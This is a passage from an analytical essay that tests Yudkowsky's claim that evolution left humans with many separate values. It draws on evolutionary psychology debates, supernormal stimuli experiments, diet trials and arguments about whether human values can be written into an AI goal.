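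Participants did just as well with invented customs, such as giving cassava root to anyone who gets a tattoo on his face. This counts against the simplest rival explanation, which was that people do well with drinking ages because they know the rule and can remember someone breaking it. Cosmides and colleagues add that children can detect cheats at three or four, and that the Shiwiar, who hunt and garden in the Ecuadorian Amazon, show the same pattern as people in industrial countries.

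Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak proposed that people learn a general way of reasoning about permission, which covers exchanges and much else. Cosmides and her colleagues replied with experiments on permission rules in which cheating was unlikely. People looked less carefully for violations that were accidental, brought the violator no benefit, or were hard to commit.

Sperber, Cara and Girotto (1995), in *Relevance theory explains the selection task*, argued for a third explanation, that people choose whichever cards seem relevant given how they understand the wording and context. Girotto, Kemmelmeier and colleagues (2001), in *Inept reasoners or pragmatic virtuosos?*, found that changing the context could produce either pattern of answers from the same rule, whether the rule described something or imposed an obligation. In *Does the selection task detect cheater-detection?*, Sperber and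 Girotto concluded that nobody had yet tested Cosmides's hypothesis, because the evidence came almost entirely from this one puzzle.

The critics have a good case. People reason better about cheating, but they may have learned to, since even a three-year-old has had plenty of practice with rules like "no pudding until you finish your peas". The experiments also test reasoning, while the godshatter account is about what people want, and a person could be good at spotting cheats without minding them.

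### Mate preferences in 37 cultures

The psychologist David Buss studied desires more directly. In a study published in 1989, he and his collaborators asked 10,047 people in 37 samples from 33 countries what they wanted in a husband or wife. Participants rated 18 characteristics from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (indispensable).

Women rated good financial prospects significantly higher than men did in 36 of the 37 samples. Men rated good looks higher than women did in all 37, and the difference was significant in 34. On average, men wanted a wife about 2.7 years younger and women wanted a husband about 3.4 years older. Buss had predicted these differences, reasoning that ancestral women needed help raising children and ancestral men gained from choosing fertile partners.

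Alice Eagly and Wendy Wood offered another explanation in 1999. Where women have little access to money of their own, they have a good reason to marry someone who has it. Eagly and Wood reanalysed Buss's data and found that some of the differences were smaller in countries where men and women were more equal.

In a paper published in 2020, Kathryn Walter and colleagues repeated the study with 14,399 people in 45 countries and found the same differences in age, looks and money. Couples were closer in age in more equal countries, but equality didn't reliably predict the other differences. This weakens Eagly and Wood's explanation but doesn't rule it out, because men have historically controlled more wealth in nearly every country where anyone could run such a survey. The biologist Jerry Coyne, once a critic of evolutionary psychology, wrote in *Sex with a stranger?* (Why Evolution Is True,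 2021) that replicated findings about human behaviour had softened his view.

The similarities between men and women matter more to the godshatter account than the differences. Both sexes ranked kindness and intelligence above looks and money. An inherited set of wants could explain this, but so could the fact that anyone who lives with someone for decades will be happier if that person is kind.

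### Plausible stories

In 1979 the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin published the best-known attack on this way of explaining traits. They began with St Mark's in Venice, where mosaics fill the tapering triangular spaces beneath the dome, which they called spandrels. Any dome on round arches creates these spaces, but the mosaics fit so well that a visitor might think the architect had made the spaces for them. Gould and Lewontin complained that biologists divided animals into separate traits, invented a use for each, and invented another when the first one failed. They wanted biologists to consider by-products, chance and the constraints of growth as well.

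One study that Gould and Lewontin criticized looked at two pairs of mountain bluebirds. A researcher put a stuffed male near each nest three times, the first time before the eggs were laid. The resident male attacked the model most the first time, which the researcher explained as a defence against being cuckolded. Gould and Lewontin pointed out that by the second visit, the male might have learned that the model was a dummy. The researcher could have tested this by showing the model to other males for the first time after the eggs were laid.

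Tooby and Cosmides replied that a good hypothesis about a trait's function predicts facts that nobody knew. If pregnancy sickness protects embryos from plant toxins, as Margie Profet proposed, it should be worst when the embryo is most vulnerable and should put women off foods that contain those toxins. They also saw nothing wrong with explaining known facts, since geologists do the same with the Himalayas.

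Their reply shows that the method is sound when people make and test such predictions. Yudkowsky's history of how human planning evolved doesn't yet meet that standard, because he didn't use it to make any new prediction that could have proved him wrong.

The philosopher David Buller went through the evidence study by study in *Adapting Minds* (2005). He doubted that anyone knew the problems of ancestral life in enough detail to infer specific mechanisms from them. He also argued that people no longer have Stone Age minds, because selection has continued since then, and that there is no single universal human nature, because selection can preserve several types in the same population. He suggested that women's apparent preference for rich men might partly reflect a general tendency to marry within one's class, since many of the women in the studies were well off themselves.

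Steven Pinker answered a similar complaint about Stone Age minds in *Pinker weighs in on the evolutionary psychology is impossible paper* (Why Evolution Is True, 2020). He said the environment people are adapted to is a weighted combination of all past selection pressures, up to the present. It need not be the life of hunter-gatherers, though he said even many evolutionary psychologists forget this. He also called "module" a misleading metaphor, because specialized systems in the brain share information, as the digestive and circulatory systems share nutrients.

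### Matching modern minds to ancient ones

The philosopher Subrena Smith argues in *Is Evolutionary Psychology Possible?* (2019) that evolutionary psychology is impossible. She says its practitioners have to match a mechanism in living people to one in their ancestors. This means showing that the ancestral mechanism existed, that the modern one descends from it, and that the modern one has the same function because of that descent. She doesn't see how anyone could show this, since minds leave no fossils.

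Smith's summary, *Why Evolutionary Psychology (Probably) Isn't Possible* (2020), objects to inferring psychological mechanisms from the problems our ancestors had to solve. Ancestors who couldn't escape predators would have died out, but escaping predators can count as one problem or as many smaller ones, such as noticing a snake, judging its distance and choosing where to run. Nothing settles which division is right, so nobody can say how many mechanisms to look for.

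In *Is evolutionary psychology impossible?*, the anthropologist Edward Hagen answers Smith with an example from her own paper. She accepts that the eye-blink reflex evolved to protect the eye, partly because all mammals have it. Hagen points out that the same kind of comparison supports inherited mechanisms for attachment, maternal care and avoiding infection. He also thinks she asks for too much certainty, since scientists usually choose the best available explanation without direct evidence for every part of it. Coyne similarly objected, in *Did a philosopher make evolutionary psychology impossible?* (2020), that no trait in any species could meet her standard.

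Hagen concedes that traits found only in humans are harder cases. He discusses language, where the genetic evidence is only suggestive, and admits that his field has probably made too little use of comparisons with other species. So Smith's argument fails against hunger, lust and parental care, but it is a serious objection to the claim that people inherited a specific desire for honour or music.

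### Mechanisms that people learn from each other

Another problem is that a specialized mechanism in an adult brain can come from learning. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, so nobody thinks that people evolved to read. Yet practised readers all over the world have a patch of cortex, in nearly the same place, that responds to written words.

In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), the psychologist Cecilia Heyes uses reading as a model for how children acquire other mental skills. She argues that they also learn from other people how to imitate, understand other minds and even use language. They inherit a "starter kit", which includes a tendency to look at faces, an unusually tolerant temperament and powerful general abilities to learn.

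Imitation is her strongest case. Psychologists long believed that newborns copied adults who stuck out their tongues. In 2016 Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues reported testing 106 babies with 11 gestures and other actions at four ages up to nine weeks. They found no evidence that the babies imitated any of them, although supporters of newborn imitation dispute the study's methods.

Moore, Witherington and colleagues (2022), in *How Deep Do We Have to Go to Rehabilitate Evolutionary Psychology?*, reject more of the Santa Barbara programme than Heyes does, and argue that its basic assumptions are incompatible with taking development seriously. But Heyes's theory is mostly about ways of thinking, so someone can accept all of it and still believe that babies inherit motives such as hunger, pain and a need for company.

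### Shard theory

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, two AI researchers, applied a similar idea to values in *The shard theory of human values* (2022). They assume that most of the cortex starts out roughly random and that genes specify fairly simple reward circuits elsewhere in the brain. In their account, the brain then learns to predict what it will sense and repeats whatever led to reward.

Pope and Turner give the example of a baby who tastes juice. The sweetness triggers a reward, which strengthens whatever the baby was just thinking and doing, such as reaching for a pouch she could see. Later she learns to turn round to find the pouch, and then to crawl to the room where her parents keep it. By then she has what they call a shard, a learned influence on her decisions that becomes active when juice seems available. As she learns to plan, the shard makes her more likely to choose plans that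 lead to juice. They think adult values, including care for other people, develop in the same way.

Turner had explained in an earlier post why he doubted that genes could specify such values directly. A gene can help build a sensor for sugar, because sugar is the same for everyone. But a child has to learn the concept of her family, and no gene can specify in advance which neurons will represent it.

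One critic replied that, by this reasoning, genes couldn't build a spine or a retina either. The comparison misses the point because a spine grows in a predictable place without any learning. Other animals provide a better objection. Many spiders spin a good web at the first attempt, so genes can specify elaborate behaviour. Goslings follow the first suitable moving thing they see, which is usually their mother but can be a person. Their genes can't specify what their mother looks like, but a simple rule and an early experience attach them to her. Human genes could create love for a particular child in the same way.

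Twin studies don't settle the question. Identical twins resemble each other more than fraternal twins do in political and religious attitudes, so genes affect what people value. But the effect may be indirect, since a child whose genes make risk more enjoyable may learn to value adventure. Twin studies also measure only differences between people, so they would not detect a drive that everyone inherited equally.

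### What the godshatter account needs

Shard theory and *Thou Art Godshatter* agree that selection gave people rewards rather than the goal of spreading their genes. If people mostly learn their values, those values are one step further from fitness than Yudkowsky thought, because people may not even want the things that their inherited rewards respond to. A child who first shared her toys because her parents praised her may grow up to be generous when nobody is watching. People would still have many values, since children learn from several kinds of reward in many situations.

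Yudkowsky's stronger claim, that people want each of these things because wanting it once helped their ancestors reproduce, requires many inborn drives. There is good evidence that hunger, thirst, pain, lust, attachment and the care of young are inborn, and other mammals share them. The evidence is much weaker for honour or a love of Bach. If people learn those, they come from a person's childhood and culture as much as from natural selection, and there may be no explanation of how each one increased reproduction.

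The conclusion that all people share the same basic values also depends on how much is inborn. The universality argument applies to complex machinery that people inherit, so on Pope and Turner's view it covers the systems for reward and learning but not the values those systems produce. People would then share values to the extent that they had similar childhoods, and a very different upbringing might produce quite different values. Yudkowsky can answer that all human childhoods have much in common, such as dependence on adults, other children to play with, and the need to get along with people of similar strength. This is reasonable, but it relies on shared circumstances as well as shared genes.

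## What do exaggerated stimuli show about stand-ins for a goal?

Whether people inherit a desire or learn it, the desire responds to something a brain can detect, such as sweetness, and not to reproduction itself. Sweetness is a proxy, a measurable thing that an animal pursues because it usually accompanies what matters. Biologists have tested how animals respond to things their ancestors never encountered. Sometimes an animal responds more strongly to a crude imitation than to the real thing. Biologists call such an imitation a supernormal stimulus.

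### Gull chicks and a red rod

An adult herring gull has a yellow bill with a red patch on the lower half. Chicks peck at the patch, and the parent brings up food for them. In the 1940s the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen showed chicks model heads with patches of different colours and counted the pecks. In the results he published in 1948, chicks pecked more at a black patch than at a red one, though later writers often cite the experiment as proof that chicks prefer red.

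Tinbergen came to think he had caused this by showing the red-patched model more often. He adjusted his figures but never ran the corrected experiment. Sixty years later, ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009), in *Tinbergen revisited*, ran both versions with copies of his models. When they showed the red-patched model more often, the chicks lost interest in it and it was not the favourite. When they showed every model equally often, red came first and the other models kept their order. Tinbergen's correction was therefore about right. But Carel ten Cate complains, in an abstract that the blogger Machteld (2013) reproduced, that published accounts of the study, including Tinbergen's own, drifted further and further from the original data.

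The supernormal stimulus came from a different experiment, which Tinbergen published with Albert Perdeck in 1950. They found that chicks pecked most at a thin red rod with three white rings near its tip, which looks very little like a gull. Tinbergen and Perdeck reported no statistical tests. Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, repeated the comparison with 31 incubator-hatched chicks of a related species. In 30 seconds, the chicks pecked the rod 21.7 times on average, 27% more than the 17.1 times they pecked a card model of an adult's head.

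Tinbergen and Perdeck had suggested that a chick crouching in the nest sees its parent's bill from below, which makes the bill look narrow and the red patch long. Ross-Smith made a model of that view, and the chicks pecked it no more than they pecked the ordinary head. She noted that chicks of some species whose adults have no red patch prefer exaggerated models too.

To find out which of the rod's features mattered, she added them to the ordinary head one at a time and showed the results to 22 more chicks. The ordinary head got 10.4 pecks and the rod 20.9. Adding three white stripes to the head raised its score to 17.1, while making the bill longer or thinner made almost no difference. Chicks responded best to rods about 3 to 4.5 mm thick and less to rods of 1 mm or 12 mm, so more exaggeration did not always produce more pecking.

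The effect disappeared in another of her experiments, in which the chicks also saw heads with three of the rod's four unusual features. They pecked the ordinary head 20.1 times and the rod 22.0 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ross-Smith suspected that seeing so many attractive models had made the chicks keener to peck at everything.

It is also unclear whether the chicks take the rod for food. Gull parents feed their young worms and small fish, which can be thin, reddish or striped. In an earlier study, chicks called to models of heads but were fairly quiet while pecking at rods, as if the rods were food. Ross-Smith found some evidence for this idea but could not rule out that the preference is an accident of how the chicks' nervous system works. If they do take the rod for food, the rod is a poor example of an exaggerated parent.

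### Large eggs and beer bottles

When an egg lies just outside the nest, a herring gull rolls it back in with its bill. Gerard Baerends, a student of Tinbergen's, used this habit to study what a gull looks for in an egg. According to University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*, he decorated about 200 fake eggs and took them to a colony on the Dutch island of Terschelling. Over twelve breeding seasons between 1951 and 1974, his group developed a method in which gulls chose between two dummy eggs, according to Ruwet (1999), *L'univers du goéland argenté (Larus argentatus)*.

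The group tried dummies from half to twice the length of a normal egg, and the gulls were generally more likely to return the larger ones to the nest. They also preferred green eggs to brown ones, although their own are usually brownish. They preferred a green dummy with dense dark speckles, one and a half times the size of a real egg, to the real egg. They also had a weaker preference for the normal size, which the researchers attributed to fear of the biggest dummies.

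Preferring the larger of two eggs does a gull no harm as long as every egg within reach is real. No gull lays an egg twice the normal length, so selection never favored an upper limit on the preference.

Animals can meet this kind of overstimulation outside the laboratory, although Harvard Gazette's *Playing on our instincts* (2010) states that they do not. Ross-Smith gives the example of the cuckoo chick, whose large, colourful mouth and intense begging calls can stimulate its foster parents more than their own young do. Jewel beetles in Western Australia encountered exaggerated stimuli at the roadside.

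The males of this large brown beetle fly a metre or two above the ground, looking for females, which are bigger and cannot fly. Australian Geographic's *Australia's beer-loving jewel beetle* reports that in September 1981, two entomologists working near Dongara saw males trying to mate with 375 ml beer bottles. They set out four more bottles on open ground, and two attracted beetles within 30 minutes. The entomologists saw six males mount bottles in total, and every male stayed until they removed him. One held on while ants bit his genitals. The bottles had long been dry, so the beer did not attract the beetles, according to WGBH's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013).

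In *Beetles on the Bottle* (1983), Gwynne and Rentz suggested that the males responded to the colour of the glass and to light reflecting from small bumps on it, which resembles the reflection from a female's pitted wing cases. This is a reasonable guess, but observations of six beetles and one kind of bottle can't show which feature attracted them, or whether a male would choose a bottle over a female beside it. The harm to the males is better established. In Live Science's *Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles*, David Rentz said that ants dragged beetles off the glass and that pieces of many beetles lay around the more attractive bottles.

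### How a response can peak outside the familiar range

An animal never meets exactly the same stimulus twice, so it has to generalize, which means responding to new things according to how they resemble familiar ones. In *A century of generalization*, Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003) reviewed experiments on insects, fish, birds, mammals and other animals and found two main patterns.

When a stimulus changes but its strength stays the same, as when a light turns from green to yellow without getting brighter, an animal's responses usually peak close to the familiar stimulus and fall away on both sides. When the stimulus gets stronger, as when a sound gets louder, responses often keep rising, so the animal responds considerably more to a stimulus stronger than any it knows. *The Geometry of Stimulus Control* tries to derive such effects from the way sense organs react to stimuli.

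The peak can also move when an animal has learned to avoid something similar to what it seeks. Suppose it finds food behind discs of size 10 and none behind discs of size 8. In a traditional model, it acquires a tendency to approach that is strongest at 10 and a weaker tendency to avoid that is strongest at 8, and both fade with distance. With made-up strengths of 100 and 60, its response to a disc of size *x* is

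response = 100 × e^(−(*x* − 10)² ÷ 8) − 60 × e^(−(*x* − 8)² ÷ 8)

This gives about 64 at size 10, 69 at size 11 and 53 at size 12. The animal responds more to size 11, which it has never seen, than to the size that brought food, because size 11 is further from the discs that brought nothing. Psychologists call this peak shift.

Ghirlanda and Enquist found no difference in principle between peak shift and supernormal stimulation, and the general patterns were much the same for learned and inherited responses. A beetle whose ancestors only had to tell females from stones and leaves could therefore have come to respond most to something browner and shinier than any female. The beetle need not have a mental image of a perfect female and mistake the bottle for her.

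Neither pattern means a response grows without limit. Pigeons trained to peck at one brightness and not at another pecked most at a brightness further from the unrewarded one, but when experimenters tested a wide enough range of brightnesses, every bird's responses eventually fell.

### Candy bars and video games

Yudkowsky applied the idea to people in *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization*, which LessWrong dates to 16 March 2007, about eight months before the series on evolution. His main example is a candy bar, which he says contains more concentrated sugar, salt and fat than anything in the ancestral environment. He describes its flavour as "a point in tastespace that wasn't in the training dataset", using a machine learning term for the foods that shaped human taste.

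The claim is wrong for sugar alone, because honey is about four-fifths sugar, more than most candy bars, and hunter-gatherers eat it eagerly. But our ancestors never encountered a food that combined as much sugar, fat and salt as a candy bar and that anyone could buy cheaply, with no risk of bee stings.

His other main example is video games. At least three people had died after playing online for days without rest, and he asks how a game can become so absorbing that a player would rather keep going after 57 hours than eat or sleep. He guesses at some of the methods, such as challenges that are neither too easy nor impossible, rewards at unpredictable intervals, a score that keeps rising, and the company of other players.

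Yudkowsky's explanation of why such products exist is more original than the examples. A company can find a superstimulus without a theory of human evolution. If a game that is 5% more addictive can take half a competitor's customers, companies will keep looking for the next 5%, and after fifteen such steps the leading game is more than twice as addictive as the first. This process can take products beyond anything our ancestors experienced, and it continues even when a product begins to hurt its users, unless they stop buying it. They may not stop, because people can taste sweetness but not whether a food is healthy.

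The essay supports this with anecdotes and does not measure how much more tempting products have become. Yudkowsky acknowledged that playing video games until death was "still the exception rather than the rule". Customers also choose by price, convenience and reputation. One commenter found some games unusually addictive and had avoided buying *World of Warcraft* for that reason. The commenter pointed out that the most addictive games would lose sales if enough people did the same.

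### What diet trials show

Food offers a better test than games because researchers can control what people eat and weigh them afterwards. In 2019 Kevin Hall and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health reported a trial in which 20 adults lived in a research hospital for four weeks. They ate ultra-processed food, made largely from refined ingredients and additives, for two weeks and minimally processed food for the other two, in random order. The two menus offered the same amounts of calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt, and participants could eat as much as they liked.

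Participants ate about 500 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet than on the other diet. They gained 0.9 kg in two weeks on the ultra-processed diet and lost 0.9 kg on the other. This is good evidence that something about modern food can lead people to eat more than they need.

The trial is weaker evidence that sweetness is responsible. Both menus offered the same amount of sugar, and participants rated the two kinds of meal as about equally pleasant. They ate the ultra-processed meals faster, and the solid food in those meals had more calories per gram, so they may have swallowed many calories before they felt full. Fullness would then be the proxy that failed, since it would depend partly on the bulk of a meal and the time spent eating it. But the trial did not vary speed or density separately, so it can't confirm this.

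In a longer trial reported in 2025, Samuel Dicken and colleagues delivered food to 55 adults in England who were overweight or obese. Participants ate a minimally processed diet and an ultra-processed diet for eight weeks each, and both diets followed the British government's advice on healthy eating. They lost about 2.1% of their body weight on the minimally processed diet and 1.1% on the ultra-processed one. The difference is in the same direction as Hall's result, but people lost weight even on the ultra-processed diet, so industrial processing doesn't by itself make people gain weight.

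In another trial, reported in 2025, Eva Čad and colleagues in the Netherlands gave 180 adults many, some or few sweet-tasting foods for six months. No differences emerged between the groups in liking for sweetness or in body weight. The lack of effect on liking is consistent with an inborn taste, although a habit formed in childhood might be just as stable. The similar body weights also suggest that sweet flavours alone don't make people overeat.

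None of these researchers set out to test an evolutionary explanation, and none compared modern food with what hunter-gatherers ate. The trials support the claim that appetite can be a poor guide to eating when food is cheap and abundant, but not Yudkowsky's simpler picture, in which food makers succeed by matching food ever more closely to people's taste buds.

### Two ways a proxy can fail

Yudkowsky's candy bar example combines two failures with different remedies. One happens when circumstances change so that the proxy no longer correlates with the criterion. Suppose an animal always takes the sweetest food available. The invented numbers below show how each food affects the animal's reproduction.

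| Food | Sweetness | Value when food is scarce | Value when food is plentiful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Berries | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Honey | 6 | 6 | −3 |

Always taking the sweetest food is the best policy when food is scarce, but it means choosing the worst food every time when food is plentiful and extra calories do harm. This happens even if the only choices are berries and leaves, and nobody has invented a new food or searched for a tempting one. Contraception is largely a failure of this kind, because it lets people have sex without having children.

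The other failure can happen while circumstances stay the same. Suppose that food is scarce again and that ordinary foods range evenly from 1 to 6 in sweetness, with value equal to sweetness. One food in a thousand is a fake with a sweetness of 10 and no value. An animal that inspects five foods and takes the sweetest will pick a fake about 0.5% of the time, and its choices will have an average value of 5.4. If it inspects 5,000 foods, it will pick a fake 99.3% of the time, and the average value will fall to about 0.04. Sweetness is still as good a guide to the typical food, but the animal does worse because inspecting more foods makes it more likely to find a fake.

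Searching less helps with the second failure but not the first. In the second example, an animal that chose a food at random would get an average value of about 3.5, far better than the thorough searcher does. In the first example, the animal needs a different criterion, such as a taste for sweetness that fades once it has stored enough fat.

Something other than the fooled animal can do the search. Baerends did it in the gull experiments, when he made 200 eggs. Natural selection searched among cuckoos, since those that begged more effectively left more young, and farmers searched among hens by breeding from those that laid the most. The beer bottle is closer to the first failure, because people dropped it in the beetles' habitat for reasons that had nothing to do with beetles. Candy bar manufacturers search for what sells, and their customers already have plenty to eat.

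### What can correct the response

The experiments usually last minutes, and animals often respond less to the same stimulus later on. In the study by ten Cate and colleagues, chicks lost interest in the model they saw most often. Ross-Smith's chicks pecked less at the third object she showed them than at the first. Her heavier chicks, which were presumably older and had seen more of their parents, responded less than lighter ones to flat card models and more to realistic heads. Even so, experience can make an artificial stimulus more attractive, as when Baerends's gulls came to prefer some of the odd dummies they had sat on.

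Selection can also correct a response if the mistake reduces reproduction enough and lasts long enough. A male beetle that ignores bottles has more time for females, so any gene variant that makes males ignore bottles should spread. But even with a 3% advantage, like that of the louder rattle, the variant would take well over a hundred generations to become common. Western Australian beer bottles changed much sooner. Most are now darker and lack the bumps around the base, so they are presumably less attractive to beetles. Darryl Gwynne also argued in the Live Science interview that an occasional mating error does males little harm, because sperm takes few resources to make. If so, selection against the error will be weak.

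Yudkowsky grants in the superstimuli essay that people can notice a temptation and resist it, but he thinks this ability is limited because ancestors with too much willpower might have starved themselves for their gods. He also claims that resisting temptation uses up a limited supply of mental energy, then a popular theory in psychology. In 2016, Martin Hagger and colleagues reported that 23 laboratories had jointly tested the theory on more than 2,000 people and found an effect close to zero. Resisting temptation may still be unpleasant, but this result casts doubt on Yudkowsky's explanation of why people give in.

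People can also exercise self-control by avoiding temptation in advance. One commenter wrote that people who can't resist candy bars can choose to work somewhere without a vending machine, and that economists usually find such arrangements good enough unless people underestimate their own weakness. Another answered that supermarkets put candy beside the checkout, where customers have to wait. The Harvard Gazette's article on the psychologist Deirdre Barrett similarly says that a laboratory animal that escapes goes back to natural stimuli, but people live among the things they have made. Barrett nevertheless thinks people can do something about it.

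## Does this origin make human values too complex to write down?

Anyone who wants a machine to act on human values has to get those values into it somehow. Yudkowsky argued that a short written goal could not do this, and part of his reason was the way natural selection made people. His argument, which he spread over several essays, has four steps:

1. Natural selection favoured a single criterion but left people with many separate drives.
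2. People want what these drives aim at for its own sake, not as a means to one further thing.
3. No short principle generates all the judgments that people make as a result.
4. A short written goal will therefore leave out some of what people value.

In *Fake Utility Functions*, Yudkowsky concluded that people should no more expect to compress human morality into a simple utility function than to compress a large computer file into 10 bits, which can distinguish only 1,024 possibilities. He measured the complexity of values by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output. A very short program can print a million alternating zeros and ones, but a program that prints the results of a million coin tosses almost always has to contain the whole list.

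### The mother in the burning building

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagines someone in a wheelchair whose elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The person has an Outcome Pump, a mindless device that keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. It can't take instructions in English, so the user identifies the mother with a photograph and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main then explodes and throws her body high into the air.

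If the user forbids explosions, the mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. The first two rows of the table come from the story, and the others are further conditions based on Yudkowsky's later questions.

| Condition added to the wish | An outcome that still meets the wish | What the wish leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| She gets far from the centre of the building | An explosion throws out her body | Her life |
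| The building does not explode | She falls from a window and breaks her neck | Her life again |
| She survives | She escapes with horrible burns | Her health |
| She is unhurt | A giant purple monster seizes her and carries her out | Her state of mind |
| She is not traumatized | She lands safely on a desert island | Her family and friends |
| She stays in touch with them | A stranger dies in her place | Other people's lives |

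A longer list would still not be enough, because the user also cares how much of one thing to give up for another. Most people would accept the death of the family dog to save the mother, but would prefer to save both. Yudkowsky asks whether it would be acceptable for a convicted murderer to die in the rescue, and whether it matters if the murderer dies trying to help. Yudkowsky also asks whether the mother's life would be worth the loss of every copy and memory of a Bach fugue.

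The Outcome Pump has an Emergency Regret Button, and every wish automatically counts pressing it as extremely bad. The button doesn't cover everything the user forgot to specify, though it seems to, because the device avoids only outcomes in which he presses it. The device can still produce an outcome he would regret, as when a burning beam kills him before he can reach the button.

Some readers doubted that the device would behave so badly, and the essay's own rules partly support them. Under those rules, the chance of ending up with an outcome is proportional to

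its ordinary probability × (1 − its reset probability)

Suppose the chance that firefighters rescue the mother is one in ten and the chance of an explosion is one in a million. If the device resets time after 99% of rescues and never after an explosion, a rescue is still 1,000 times as likely as an explosion (0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, against 0.000001). If it resets time after 99.999999% of rescues, an explosion becomes 1,000 times as likely as a rescue. So an incomplete wish is much more dangerous when the device rejects almost everything except extreme results.

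One reader suggested asking only that the mother be a certain distance away after 20 minutes, since an ordinary rescue is the most likely way for that to happen. This wish would be safer, although a dead mother outside the building would still satisfy it. Another reader thought the device might corrupt its own sensors, and none of the conditions in the table rules that out.

A person can safely make the same request to a kind neighbour, because the neighbour already cares about the mother's life and would never consider blowing up the building. Yudkowsky concluded that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". He allowed an exception for a genie that shared all the wisher's standards of judgment, which could safely be given a wish as short as "I wish for you to do what I should wish for".

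### Arguments for a single principle

Some people told Yudkowsky that a superintelligence would be safe if its only goal were to maximize complexity. When he asked what would happen to a mother's love for her children, they replied that the machine would encourage the relationship because it was complicated.

Yudkowsky answered that a machine whose goal really was complexity would look for something more complex than families, and would replace them if it found it. Someone who recommends complexity because it leads to mothers loving their children already values that love. If they cared only about complexity, they would say that the love was good because it was complex, and that a simpler love would be worth less.

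This is a good test for any proposed single principle. It exposes people who chose the principle because they liked some of its consequences, but someone who also accepts the unpleasant ones can pass it.

### Do many drives have to produce complex values?

The number of drives that selection left is some reason to expect complex values, but it doesn't prove that people have them, because many causes can have a simple result. Thousands of gene variants affect a person's height, but height is one number. In the same way, hunger, sex and friendship might all have evolved separately and still have led people to want one thing, such as pleasure. The better evidence comes from what people want now. In *Fake Utility Functions*, Yudkowsky treats it as a known fact that people value many things, and points out that a mother doesn't need moral philosophy to love her daughter. If he is right, human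 values are complex however they arose.

The growing list of conditions in the burning building doesn't prove complexity either. Yudkowsky compares it with a programmer who tries to teach a computer to add by entering sums one at a time, such as 15 + 15 = 30 and 15 + 16 = 31. The programmer will never finish, even though a very short rule generates every sum. An endless list of corrections may only mean that nobody has found the rule. To show that morality is different, Yudkowsky also needs the claim that no short principle underlies it.

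A hedonist rejects that claim because she believes that only pleasure and pain matter in the end. She can accept that a mother doesn't love her daughter for the sake of pleasure and still hold that love is good only because it makes lives more pleasant. Yudkowsky's evidence is about how people's motives work, so it can't refute the hedonist's view of what is good.

Many people reject hedonism when they consider the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give them any pleasant life they liked while they floated in a tank. This suggests they care about more than pleasure. But some may just dislike changing their lives. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reported that when students imagined they were already in such a machine, about half chose to stay if told only that their real life would be different.

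Hedonists also have to define pleasure before a machine can pursue it. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky mentions a tiny agent whose happiness counter stands at a googolplex (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros). Most hedonists would deny that the counter is happiness. If pleasure is one simple kind of process in brains, they may be able to write a short definition that excludes the counter, but nobody has yet done so.

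A preference utilitarian holds that we should satisfy people's preferences as far as possible. This principle is short because it refers to people's preferences instead of listing them. A machine that followed it would get the details from people, much as the neighbour in the burning building gets them from his own conscience. So a short written goal must omit something if it lists what people value, but not necessarily if it refers to what they value.

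Yudkowsky accepted that a goal could refer to people in this way, and in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* he had proposed one that did. The difficulty is making the reference exact. A preference utilitarian has to decide whose preferences count, how to weigh them against each other, and what to do about preferences that rest on mistakes. The easiest way for a machine to satisfy preferences might also be to change them. According to a page on Arbital, a website on which Yudkowsky wrote about AI, a formula for working out human values from evidence might be much shorter than the values themselves, but as of 2017 every formal proposal for such a formula had met an immediate objection.

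### How much room does the genome leave?

People's inborn motives can't be more complex than the genome that builds them. Hledík and colleagues cited an estimate that selection constrains about 250 million bases of human DNA. At two bits per base, this is at most about 62 megabytes, roughly the text of 120 novels. Most of that DNA builds livers, bones and other things that have little to do with motives, so the part that shapes motives must be smaller, though it could still be far too long to state in a sentence.

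The limit doesn't apply to what people learn. A brain has about 100 trillion connections between its cells, far more than the genome could specify one by one, and experience changes them throughout life. A complete description of an adult's values could therefore be longer than her genome. If Pope and Turner are right that people learn most of their values from a few simple rewards, the machinery everyone shares may be fairly simple even though each adult's values are complex.

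The genome's 62 megabytes are small next to the files that hold today's language models, which can take up hundreds of gigabytes, so a computer could easily store a description of people's inborn motives. Complexity is a problem for the people who have to write that description.

### Complex, unknown and hard to write down

Human values may be hard to write down both because they are complex and because people don't fully know what they are. These are separate obstacles. A telephone directory is complex, but the phone company can easily write it down because it knows every number. A safe's combination may be only six digits, but a thief can't write it down without knowing it. In Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), the AI researcher Dorsa Sadigh said that people asked what they want from a self-driving car will answer "collision avoidance",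 then discover their other preferences when they meet a car so cautious that it goes too slowly.

Computers can also learn from examples to do things for which nobody can write out a complete rule, such as recognizing cats in photographs. In a 2017 research agenda, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, used this example to suggest that a machine might similarly learn human intentions that no programmer could write down.

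Human judgments may also be inconsistent, in which case no formula will reproduce all of them, whether people write it or a machine learns it. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, based this argument on theorems philosophers had proved about populations. Suppose one world has a million people with a well-being of 100 each, for a total of 100 million. Another has a billion people whose lives are barely worth living, at 1 each, for a total of a billion. A rule that maximizes total well-being ranks the second world higher. A rule that maximizes the average avoids this, but it ranks the first world lower if one more happy person, with a well-being of 90, joins it. Most people dislike both results. Eckersley concluded that AI systems should not have a utility function of the usual kind. Inconsistency is a different problem from complexity, because no formula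 would solve it, however long.

### What labelled examples leave open

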